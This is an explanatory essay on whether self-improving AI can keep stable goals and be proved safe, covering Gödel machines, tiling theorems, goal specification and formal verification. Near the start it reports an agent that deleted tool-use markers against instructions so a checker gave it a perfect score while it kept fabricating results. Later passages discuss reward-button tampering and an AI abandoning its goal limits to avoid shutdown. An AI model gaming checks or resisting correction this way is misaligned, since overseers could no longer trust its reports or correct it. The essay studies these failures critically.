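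One run of the search on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and progress was uneven. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both. A Gödel machine could have accepted them only with a proof that they would lead to improvements later, and nobody knows how to produce such a proof.

Zhang and colleagues report a more serious failure from a separate experiment. The language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool and made up the result. They asked the system to fix this and scored each agent from 0 to 2. The agent's software recorded special markers whenever it really used a tool, and a hidden checker detected false claims by looking for the model's imitations of those markers. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67. Another, agent 114, scored a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers, against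 its instructions, which left the checker with nothing to detect even though the model still invented results. This kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the checking code.

Proof would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in what Zhang and colleagues measured. If the utility function had been the checker's score, a Gödel machine could have proved that removing the markers would increase its expected utility. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but they also kept the agents in isolated environments with time limits and monitored the changes.

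They gave up any assurance about untested cases and later generations when they dropped proof. A Gödel machine's proof accounts for all the rewrites that will follow, whereas a test score measures one agent on one set of tasks. Relying on a test score may be acceptable for a file editor, but it is much less acceptable for code that affects an AI's goals, where Yudkowsky had rejected testing.

### Bringing back a guarantee

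Some successors try to look further ahead without proof. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants as well as its own score. This method estimates what the original Gödel machine was supposed to prove. Another successor, Hyperagents, lets the system edit its own self-modification procedure, which gives it more freedom but no new guarantee.

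*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) restores a guarantee, though one weaker than proof. Its system accepts a change only with strong statistical evidence that the change improves a specified score. The system proposes and confirms changes in separate processes, and limits the risk of error over the whole series of changes.

One simple way to set such a limit is to allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting the first change and to halve the allowance each time, which keeps the total below 5%. Each change therefore needs stronger evidence than the last. The allowance for the twentieth change is about one in 21 million, and confirming that change takes roughly four or five times as many tests as confirming an equally large improvement at the start. A system that can't run enough tests will reject good changes. Wu and colleagues measured this tradeoff in numerical and synthetic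 experiments, but not in an AI that redesigns itself.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) cites their work along with newer methods for testing many changes in sequence. One method treats evidence as a bet. Suppose a tester starts with $1 and bets repeatedly, at fair odds, that a change is an improvement. If it isn't, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore look at the results after every task and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

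Such guarantees also depend on test results continuing to predict performance on new cases. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines when this holds for a system that can change how it learns. If the system can become flexible enough to memorize any set of examples, a high score on those examples no longer shows that it has learned anything useful. Fresh tests would expose memorization, but they wouldn't correct a badly chosen score. Agent 114 could have passed any number of fresh tests because it really had improved by the checker's measure.

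## Do goals stay stable when agents reason with probabilities?

A real AI would rarely have a proof that an action is safe, so it would estimate probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The results about proof-based agents don't apply to such an AI. It may avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it also loses the simple kind of trust that proofs allow.

### Two problems left over from 2013

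Suppose an agent, A, wants to hand a chemical plant to its successor, B. If both reason by proof from the same axioms, A can accept any theorem B proves, whatever else A knows, because new facts never invalidate a proof.

New facts can lower a probability, though. Suppose B reads a clean inspection report and decides a valve is 99% likely to be safe. A has read the same report but also knows the inspector takes bribes, so it estimates 70%. If the rule is to open a valve only when it is at least 95% likely to be safe, B would open this one and A wouldn't. A therefore can't approve B just because B follows A's rule. Even if A told B everything it knows, B would keep learning, and its probabilities would change in ways A can't foresee.

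Limited computing power causes another problem. A can't examine every possible successor to find the best, and it isn't safe to accept one that is merely good enough. Suppose A accepts any successor that it expects to make at least 90 machine parts a day. An AI that cares only about paperclips might make 90 parts a day to pay for its wire, and it would pass A's test despite having different goals. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left both problems open in their 2013 paper on tiling.

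### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

To judge a successor that reasons as it does, an agent needs probabilities for statements about its own probabilities. This can lead to a contradiction. Write P(φ) for the probability that the agent assigns to φ, and let G be a sentence that means "P(G) is less than 1". If the agent knows its probabilities exactly, neither possible case works:

- If P(G) is less than 1, the agent is certain of this. But this is what G states, so P(G) must be 1.
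- If P(G) is 1, the agent is certain of that too. It is then certain that G is false, so P(G) must be 0.

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász found a way around the problem at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and a draft of their paper followed in March 2013. Their agent knows its probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. If P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the agent is certain that it does. P(G) is then 1, and the agent is certain that it is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on, while also believing that it is below 1. These beliefs don't contradict each other, because none of the lower limits reaches 1. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define its own truth. The four proved that such probabilities exist, but gave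 no practical way to compute them.

In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. If □φ in the theorem's proof means "φ is at least 90% likely", the distribution step fails, because 90% for φ and 90% for "if φ, then ψ" guarantee only 80% for ψ. If □φ means "P(φ) is 1" instead, distribution works but necessitation fails, since P(G) is 1 and the agent is certain that it isn't. But Armstrong didn't show that any probabilistic agent would tile, and an agent without the Löbian obstacle can still approve the wrong successor.

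MIRI's researchers also studied "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that let an agent form beliefs about agents like itself. With such a device, an agent could look up what its successor will do, but no real agent could do this with a successor smarter than itself.

### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It changes an old argument about betting, in which a perfectly rational agent never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose. Such an agent wouldn't pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, because it would spend $1.20 for a certain return of $1. A real agent can't meet this standard in mathematics, because a bookmaker with a faster computer could always win by betting on whether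 some enormous number is prime.

Garrabrant and his colleagues therefore asked only that the agent be hard to exploit. They imagined a market in which a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the probability the agent gives that sentence. A trader is any trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably quickly. The agent meets their criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

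For example, suppose every number that a slow program prints is even, though nobody has proved this. A trader could buy the share in "the next number is even" whenever it costs less than 90 cents, and make more than 10 cents each time. If the price kept falling below 90 cents, the trader's profits would grow without limit. The price must therefore stay above 90 cents from some point on, and by the same reasoning eventually above 99 cents, so the agent learns the pattern without a proof.

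This criterion also leads the agent to trust its future beliefs. If it assigns a sentence a probability of 60% today, it expects to assign it about 60% on average next month, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. If it supposes that it will later assign a sentence more than 80%, it assigns that sentence at least about 80% under that supposition. This resolves much of the problem with the valve when B is A's later self and remembers everything A knew. B's probabilities may fall, but A doesn't expect them to fall on average.

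Tiling remained hard, partly because these guarantees hold only in the long run. The agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, and it may make any finite number of mistakes. Such mistakes are tolerable in a market, where the agent can recover from a bad bet, but one bad rewrite might change its goals for good. The agent also can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was wise, because it never finishes seeing the consequences. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists two posts from about 2018 by a contributor called Diffractor, "Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)" and "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

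### A theorem about trust

By late 2024 Abram Demski had lost interest in the proof-based approach to tiling and thought probabilistic results could be strong enough. He knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. The following year Demski and colleagues published sketches of tiling theorems for agents that maximize expected utility. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

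An ordinary expected-utility maximizer can fail this test. Suppose a being that predicts the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so the agent would rewrite itself to pay if it could. Without that change, it refuses after seeing heads, because by then it can only lose $10.

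Demski and colleagues therefore used updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays the $10 without being rewritten. One version of the theory chooses the agent's responses to every possible situation at once. This version tiles easily, but only because the agent never has to trust a later decision.

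The more interesting theorem is about a version that chooses each response separately. It allows only modifications that fix the agent's response to one other situation, and that fixed response can't itself be a modification. For example, suppose a delivery robot picks its load in the morning and its route in the evening. In the morning it could also solder in a circuit that forces it to take the bridge. The proof that it has no reason to do so goes like this:

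1. Soldering in the circuit is worth the same as pretending to solder and then choosing the bridge. This is a *fairness* assumption. It means that the world rewards what the robot does, not how its circuits produce the behaviour.
2. Pretending to solder and then taking the bridge is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary morning action and an evening route.
3. The robot expects to do at least as well as that best combination if it leaves the route open and later takes whichever route belongs to it. Demski and colleagues call this *faith in joint argmax*.
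4. The robot is certain that the route it will judge best in the evening is the one in that combination.
5. The robot is certain that it will take the route it judges best.

So soldering is worth no more than the best action that leaves the robot's circuits alone. The robot needs to know only how it will decide, not which route it will take. MIRI had been looking for this kind of trust since 2013.

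The theorem shows only that the robot never strictly prefers to modify itself. If it is indifferent, it may still do so. The model also assumes that every modification works exactly as intended, so it doesn't address botched rewrites, which were a large part of Yudkowsky's original worry.

Step 3 is the most doubtful. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose the robot's best combination is worth 10. The robot expects to be short of time in the evening and to have a 10% chance of picking a route worth only 5. Leaving the choice open is then worth 9.5, so the robot would rather solder in the right route.

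Step 4 can fail too. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it will press red, even though it would earn more if something forced it to press green both times.

Demski and colleagues hope to replace these assumptions with a version of logical induction. One of the two difficulties they face is that an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, which are nearly arbitrary in logical induction. They want the agent to use what it learns unless it has a good reason not to.

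Another version of the coin game illustrates this. The coin may be biased, and the agent sees some practice tosses. If the $100 depends on what the agent would do after those same tosses, it should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the $100 depends on what it would do on average over the practice tosses it might have seen, it should ignore them and pay. Nobody has worked out how to make this distinction for conclusions that an agent reaches just by thinking longer.

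The other difficulty is that a full description of the agent's beliefs is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for such long sentences, but these rules still allow an agent to be certain that its beliefs will never change. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would lead to a better theorem, though they expect even that theorem to be "woefully unrealistic".

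Demski continued with the manuscript "Communication & Trust", dated September 2025. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the 2025 theorem, was also online by June 2026. It concerns an agent that expects its later choice to fall slightly short of the best. If the shortfall is at most ε, the agent's preference for modifying itself is also at most ε. According to the follow-up, errors in the other steps only add to this bound, and their average shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

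One version of the argument requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It never has to try modifying itself, because the fairness assumption lets it learn the value of hardwiring itself to take the bridge from simply taking the bridge. But some ordinary actions in a chemical plant are catastrophic, and nobody would want an AI to try them even once.

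Even if the proofs are right, an average error that shrinks to zero may not be enough. If the error at the nth decision is 1/√n, the average after a million decisions is only about 0.002, but the total is about 2,000 and still growing. The total matters because the original case for proof was that small risks add up over many rewrites.

### Letting goals change slowly

Ben Goertzel has looked for weaker guarantees. In 2010 he wanted to keep an AI's goals steady with a fixed core and an outside evaluator. He noted in *Chinese Parent Theorem* that an evaluator built the same way would need its own evaluator. The chain of evaluators would therefore have to end in something built differently, perhaps a human.

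In 2020 he considered an AI whose goal includes improving that goal in the spirit of the original. He suggested that the changes might get smaller with each revision, so that a late version of the AI could expect its goals to stay nearly the same. But he knew of nothing that would prevent the early revisions, which start from human goals, from changing those goals radically.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, rejected fixed parts for AI at or above the human level, because the rest of the system would find ways around them. He proposed giving the AI a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals may change. In the simplest case, each change can be at most c times the size of the last, where c is a fixed number below 1. If the first change has size 1 and c is 0.9, all the changes together can't exceed 1 + 0.9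 + 0.81 + … = 10. The goals eventually settle, but if c is 0.99, they could move ten times as far before they do.

Goertzel expects random disturbances to keep causing small changes, but he argues informally that the system will approach the same statistical pattern whatever state it starts in. This seems to prove too much, because if the pattern includes the AI's goals, a benevolent AI and one obsessed with paperclips would end up with the same goals. The metagoal doesn't imply this convergence, since two AIs with different goals that have stopped changing will never come to agree. Goertzel lists several ways his argument could fail, including rare catastrophes, a poor measure of the distance between goals, and an AI that puts too little effort into the metagoal.

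He also describes *moderated goal evolution*, in which goals may keep changing but by no more than a set amount in each period. An AI with enough computing power would simulate possible changes to itself and look for ones that respect the limit. Goertzel argues that its overall pattern of behaviour would probably become nearly steady under three conditions:

- The possible states of the AI stay within a bounded range, for example because its hardware is limited (*compactness*).
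- A weighted average of two workable patterns of behaviour is also workable (*convexity*).
- Small changes in the AI usually lead to small changes in the probabilities of what it does next (*continuity*).

Limiting how fast an AI's goals change doesn't limit how far they can change in total. An AI that may change its goals by 0.01 per period could move them by 10 in 1,000 periods. Goertzel accepts this because he thinks it would be foolish to expect to control such systems tightly. He suggests that an AI might abandon both metagoals and modify itself more adventurously if it couldn't otherwise survive or grow. That looks dangerous, because an AI that people were about to switch off could meet this condition.

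### The theorem that is still missing

A successful theorem would apply to an agent that has limited computing power, learns as it goes and can't predict its successor's choices. It would show that all the agent's self-modifications together reduce expected utility, as measured by the original utility function, by less than a small limit set in advance. This limit would cover permanent changes and rewrites that might go wrong. No published theorem comes close.

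Such a theorem would probably still need a fairness assumption, which real circumstances would often violate. A customer might pay more for an AI that runs on cheaper chips, or a regulator might ban a certain design, and either would give the AI a reason to change how it works. The theorem would also have to assume that the agent knows its own decision rule. A trained neural network has no such rule written down, and its predictions of its own behavior may be wrong.

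The hardest assumption to satisfy may be that the agent can estimate how well a rewrite will turn out. Logical induction makes estimates reliable through repeated feedback. An AI about to rewrite its goal code for the first time has no feedback from earlier rewrites, and if the rewrite goes wrong, the successor's goals may give it no reason to correct the mistake.

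## Can friendliness or safety be stated as a theorem?

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. "The output is the correct quotient, rounded by a stated rule" is exact enough, but "This AI is benevolent" is not, because nobody has defined "benevolent" in terms that a proof checker could use. Yudkowsky's property P avoids the need for a definition by leaving the choice of the goal function U to the designers, so a proof of P would be equally valid if they chose a bad U.

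### The reward button and the smiling faces

In one of Yudkowsky's 2004 examples, users press a reward button whenever an AI pleases them. The designers want pleased users, but a computer can't measure that directly, so suppose they define U as the total reward recorded in the AI's memory. As long as only users press the button, and only when pleased, the two go up together. They come apart once the AI has other options:

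| Event | Users pleased | Button presses | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI pleases a user, who presses the button | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The AI presses the button itself | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| The AI overwrites the total | 0 | 0 | As much as the memory can hold |

The goal could lead an AI to fill the solar system with stored numbers in this way. The AI would have property P throughout, so every successor would continue the project.

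In the example of the smiling faces, suppose the AI learns its goal from thousands of photographs of smiling people. Every photograph contains both a smile and a living person, so the AI can't tell from them which one matters. It might make tiny smiley faces, which are much easier to make than happy people. The designers could require the faces to belong to living humans, but the AI might then paralyse people's facial muscles into a grin. If they also require the people to be happy, they have to define "happy", which is harder than defining "smile".

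Each correction rules out a real failure, and a long enough list might work. But the designers would have to know the list was complete before making the goal permanent.

### When the AI's picture of the world changes

A goal can also lose its meaning after the designers have written it down. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an AI that has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms, as in classical physics. If the AI then switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an *ontology* is an agent's model of its surroundings. A proof that the AI had kept its original definition of U would still be valid, but the definition would be useless.

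In De Blanc's main example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility function gives 1 for being at the right end and 0 for being anywhere else. It then learns that the corridor has five squares, so it needs a new utility function.

De Blanc's method searches for a translation between the two models that lets each predict the other as accurately as possible. For example, if the agent translates a new square into an old one, works out the effect of a move in the old model, and translates the result back, the answer should match the new model's prediction. The agent then scores each new square from the scores of the old squares it corresponds to, weighted by probability. The first two rows below give the best translation from 10 searches and the resulting scores, and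 the last row adds a harder goal.

| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Score if the goal was old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | about 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. This case is easy because the agent's sensors distinguish the right end in both models.

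Old square 3 is harder to translate because it was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, these descriptions refer to different squares, 3 and 4. The translation favours square 4, but the programmers may have cared about the distance from the left. The original utility function fits both intentions, so the agent can't tell from it which one they had.

An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejected this because designers care about the world, and the agent might manipulate its inputs instead of changing the world, as with the reward button. He called his method ad hoc and said it would need too much computation for large models. He suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

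### Describing human wishes

Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate human wishes would spare designers from listing everything good. It might also help in an ontological crisis, since the AI could work out what people would want if they understood the new physics. But the AI would still have to identify "people" and "wishes" in its new model, so it would face a smaller crisis of the same kind.

Designers can currently specify friendliness mostly in outline. Yudkowsky described the central step, which turns knowledge of a person into that person's extrapolated wishes, as "something complicated". He warned that giving a procedure the right name doesn't make it work. A program described as extrapolating Fred's wishes could actually model Fred replaced by a potted plant and decode the movement of its leaves.

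He did suggest some measures, which he called ad hoc. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, *muddle* is how far they contradict each other, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. When spread and muddle were too high, the AI was supposed to call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. Someone could write that rule formally, but only after deciding how to measure spread and muddle and what levels are too high.

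Combining different people's wishes involves similar decisions. Yudkowsky thought that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Suppose the AI adds up the strengths of people's preferences. If 60 people want something with strength 1 and 10 people oppose it with strength 7, the opponents win by 70 to 60. If the opponents' strength is 5, they lose by 60 to 50. There is no agreed unit for comparing how strongly two people want something, and the choice of unit can decide the result. The designers would have to make this moral choice themselves, even though the proposal was meant to leave such choices to humanity.

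### Naming particular harms

Instead of trying to describe everything good, designers can specify a few harms in a narrow setting, such as a blackout on a power grid. They can already write some specifications of this kind in full. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents translated published standards for network messages into a formal language. A compiler then turned each description into a provably correct program for reading the messages. The system has handled 20 standard formats.

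This was much easier because the published standards already described a valid message in detail and the formal language served only one purpose. Few tasks have such detailed standards.

Proving safety against a list of named harms assumes that the specification covers every harm that matters. A program can meet its specification by reading a message correctly, even if the message is part of a fraud. For a grid controller, experts can review the list of harms and add to it after an accident. An AI that can act anywhere could cause too many kinds of harm for anyone to list. Naming harms therefore looks practical for specialized systems, but it gives up most of what Yudkowsky wanted from Friendly AI.

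### Comparing with doing nothing

Ammann's 2026 plan for ARIA mentions another kind of specification, which limits the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. One way to write it is

P(harm if the AI acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number chosen in advance. Suppose a storm gives the grid a 2% chance of a blackout tomorrow if the AI does nothing, and the AI can reduce this to 1%. An absolute limit of 0.1% would forbid the AI's action, even though it halves the risk. The relative limit allows it.

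This formula is exact once somebody defines "harm" and "nothing". The definition of "nothing" can determine whether an AI passes. If "nothing" means leaving the current controller in charge, the comparison is useful. If it means sending the grid no commands, a blackout may be almost certain, so even a terrible controller would pass.

The standard can also slip over time. If each new controller may add 0.01 percentage points of risk over the previous one, 100 replacements can add a full percentage point without breaking the rule. The designers could compare every controller with the original one, but they would have to write that into the specification. An AI that does nothing always passes the standard, even when it could easily have prevented a disaster.

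The comparison therefore still needs a list of harms, although it may be a better way to set the limit for each one. Choosing ε also raises the question of who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Ammann wants research on how the people affected could deliberate about such choices, and on bargaining methods for combining their preferences. Even a power grid thus raises a smaller version of Yudkowsky's problem of combining people's wishes.

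### How often the specification is wrong

Ammann writes that as proving scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A proof checker can't compare the specification with what people meant. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) points out that no algorithm can guarantee that the two match, because people express their intentions informally.

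Even very simple requests can be ambiguous. A user who asks a program to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] may want [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], and only the user knows which.

A specification can also be wrong when the request is clear. A language model wrote one for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. The specification required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates in the result. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

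Lahiri recommends testing specifications for *soundness*, which means accepting correct outputs, and *completeness*, which means rejecting wrong ones. Suppose a program must return the items shared by the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, which are 2 and 3. A specification that requires every returned item to be in both lists accepts the correct answer, so it is sound on this test. Of three wrong answers, "2 and 5", "2 alone" and "nothing", it rejects only the first, so its completeness score is one third. It would reject all three if it also required every shared item to be returned.

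Several groups have measured how often such faults occur:

- Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, ran AI-written, fully verified programs on hidden tests.
- Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, inspected a small random sample of verified programs by hand. Tegmark was a co-author, and this benchmark produced the success rates he reported in 2025.
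- *Spec-Harness* (2026) examined specifications that a verifier had already accepted.
- Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three language models 903 faulty programs with descriptions of what each should do. The models had to write specifications without knowing that the programs were faulty.
- Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit human-written specifications in a benchmark.

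| Study | Sample | Fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vempaty and colleagues | 1,080 and 1,545 verified programs, from two benchmarks | Program fails hidden tests | 11.5% and 14.8% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Small sample of verified programs | Specification too weak | About 9% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Same sample | Specification badly translated from another language | About 15% |
| *Spec-Harness* | 14,934 verified specifications | Specification requires nothing | 25.7% |
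| Wang and colleagues | Specifications for faulty programs, 490 to 727 per model | Faulty program passes verification | 4.5% to 16.9% |
| Sosso and colleagues | 161 human-written specifications | Specification arguably wrong | 50% |

These rates measure different things, so they can't be combined into a single error rate. The hidden-test figures may include faults in the tests or in the translation between programming languages. They also don't count weak specifications when the program itself is correct. On one of the two benchmarks, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of these also passed stricter checks that covered the specification.

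Wang and colleagues found that when a faulty program passed, it was usually because the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification. The strongest model let the fewest faulty programs through. But each model wrote specifications that the researchers could classify as faithful for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Many of the strongest model's specifications were too complicated to classify, so its true share of faithful ones may be higher.

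People also made many mistakes. Sosso and colleagues reported 80 errors in the benchmark, and its creators accepted all of them. Another 13 entries had ambiguous descriptions.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct support for Ammann's remark. Giving an AI agent a correct formal specification for each of 500 real software problems raised the share it solved from 85% to 95%. When the agent had to write its own specifications, it did no better than without any. Only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. The rest usually failed because they covered just part of the required behaviour.

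Tools can catch some of these faults. In *Vero* (2026), AI agents used proofs to expose specifications that contradicted each other or failed for very large inputs. Amster's *claimcheck* (2026) has one model translate a specification back into English without seeing the original request, and another compare the translation with the request. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which finds inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

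TiCoder works because its users recognize the right answer when they see it, at least for short lists. Nobody could do this for a goal that covers the whole future of humanity, since people disagree about the right answer and can't foresee most of the cases. Software developers can also correct a specification after it causes a failure, but an AI built to keep its goals would usually have a reason to prevent the correction.

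## Can learned systems in the physical world be verified?

Even a perfect specification helps only if someone can prove that the system meets it. Engineers can do this for some programs, including software that flies aircraft. They can also prove narrow facts about neural networks, mostly small ones. Nobody has yet proved that a large language model has the goals its developers intended.

### What proof has achieved for ordinary software

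seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what memory and devices each program may use. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, put the original version at 8,700 lines of C code and verified 7,500 of them. People wrote the proof by hand and a machine checked it. It took 200,000 lines, about 27 for every verified line of code, and the whole project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools.

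The team proved that the seL4 kernel always behaves as its abstract specification requires. A proof like this goes out of date whenever the code changes, but Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported keeping theirs current for almost a decade. The proofs have since grown to 1.3 million lines. According to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, no verified property has been violated since 2009.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such methods on vehicles. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards describe the tests in *The HACMS program* (2017). A team of professional attackers first took over an ordinary quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. Researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that it would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The attackers were given the source code and six weeks to break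 in remotely, but they failed.

For the next, harder test, the researchers installed seL4 on one of the quadcopter's computers and ran an unverified camera program in a separate compartment. This time the attackers started with full control of that compartment. They destroyed the camera program during a flight but couldn't get out of the compartment or affect the flight controls. The methods also worked on a Boeing helicopter big enough to carry two people, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

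These results are strong because the attackers could look for anything the researchers had missed. But the researchers hadn't proved that the quadcopter would stay in the air. They assumed the hardware worked, excluded physical attacks, and accepted that someone could jam the radio.

A system with a proof of correctness can also fail because the proof leaves out part of the system or relies on a wrong description of the hardware. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, with a proof of correctness. When researchers tested many compilers on random programs, they found bugs of both kinds in CompCert. They found no errors in the verified part after six years of processor time.

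### What verifiers prove about neural networks

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a claim about the outputs. It tries to prove the claim for every input in the range or to find a *counterexample*, an input for which the claim is false. For example, the range might be every picture that differs very slightly from one photograph of a cat, and the claim might be that the network labels them all "cat".

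Most of the best verifiers calculate limits on the output of each part of the network and split the problem when those limits are too loose. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and another outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the claim to verify is that the total never exceeds 1.

Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so a first estimate allows a total as high as 2, and the proof fails. The verifier then splits the range of x at 0. If x is positive, the second unit outputs 0, and if x is negative, the first unit does. The total is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the claim. A network with many units may need many splits, and 30 splits in a row can produce about a billion cases.

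In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 such tools performed. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the problem sets. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

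| Network's task | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences put to chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting good settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying images with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
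| Recognizing traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying images with VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the collision-avoidance problems originally took days to solve, but three tools can now solve all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The grid problems are close to the checks a controller for guaranteed-safe AI would need, because they test whether a network's predictions can badly violate limits on things like voltage and power flow.

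How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also combine their inputs in more complicated ways than VGG-16 does. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the transformer problems and removed the easiest ones, so the 77 failures don't mean the tool would fail on 39% of ordinary images.

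The verifiers can make mistakes too. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the team that proposed the problems had removed any for which it could find a counterexample. A faulty tool that always answered "proved" might therefore get a perfect score. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems, and even α,β-CROWN lost points for one incorrect answer. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to produce a proof that others can check.

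### Why a model's goals are harder to verify

The sentence classifiers in the table show how much a proof about a language network can leave out. One is meant to detect when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the classifier receives only those numbers. To create a verification problem, researchers took one such question, generated other ways of asking it, and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier would label every point in the box as a question of this kind.

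The verifier found a counterexample in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, though some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. Even when the verifier succeeded, a new way of asking the question could fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers representing each sentence.

A proof about a large model's goals would have to cover far more than a proof that a picture's label stays the same when the picture changes slightly. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts that are 100 words or fragments long. An agent also acts many times, and each action changes what it sees next. The developers would need a range of inputs that included all these situations and an exact statement of the goal, neither of which the proof about pictures provides.

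### Proofs that use a network's structure

One way to shorten a proof is to work out how the network does its task. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. With 64 possible numbers and four places in the list, there are about 16.8 million lists. A computer can prove how accurate the network is by trying them all, but this soon becomes impossible as the lists get longer.

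The networks mostly worked by giving larger numbers more attention and copying the number that got the most. A proof can use this by checking how attention differs within each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers, which is much quicker than running every list. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network.

The main difficulty was that the explanation was never exact, because each part of the network added small errors with no obvious pattern. If there are ten independent errors, each either +1 or −1, their total is typically about 3 in either direction, but a proof has to allow for 10. In a large network, these allowances could become so big that the proof would guarantee almost nothing.

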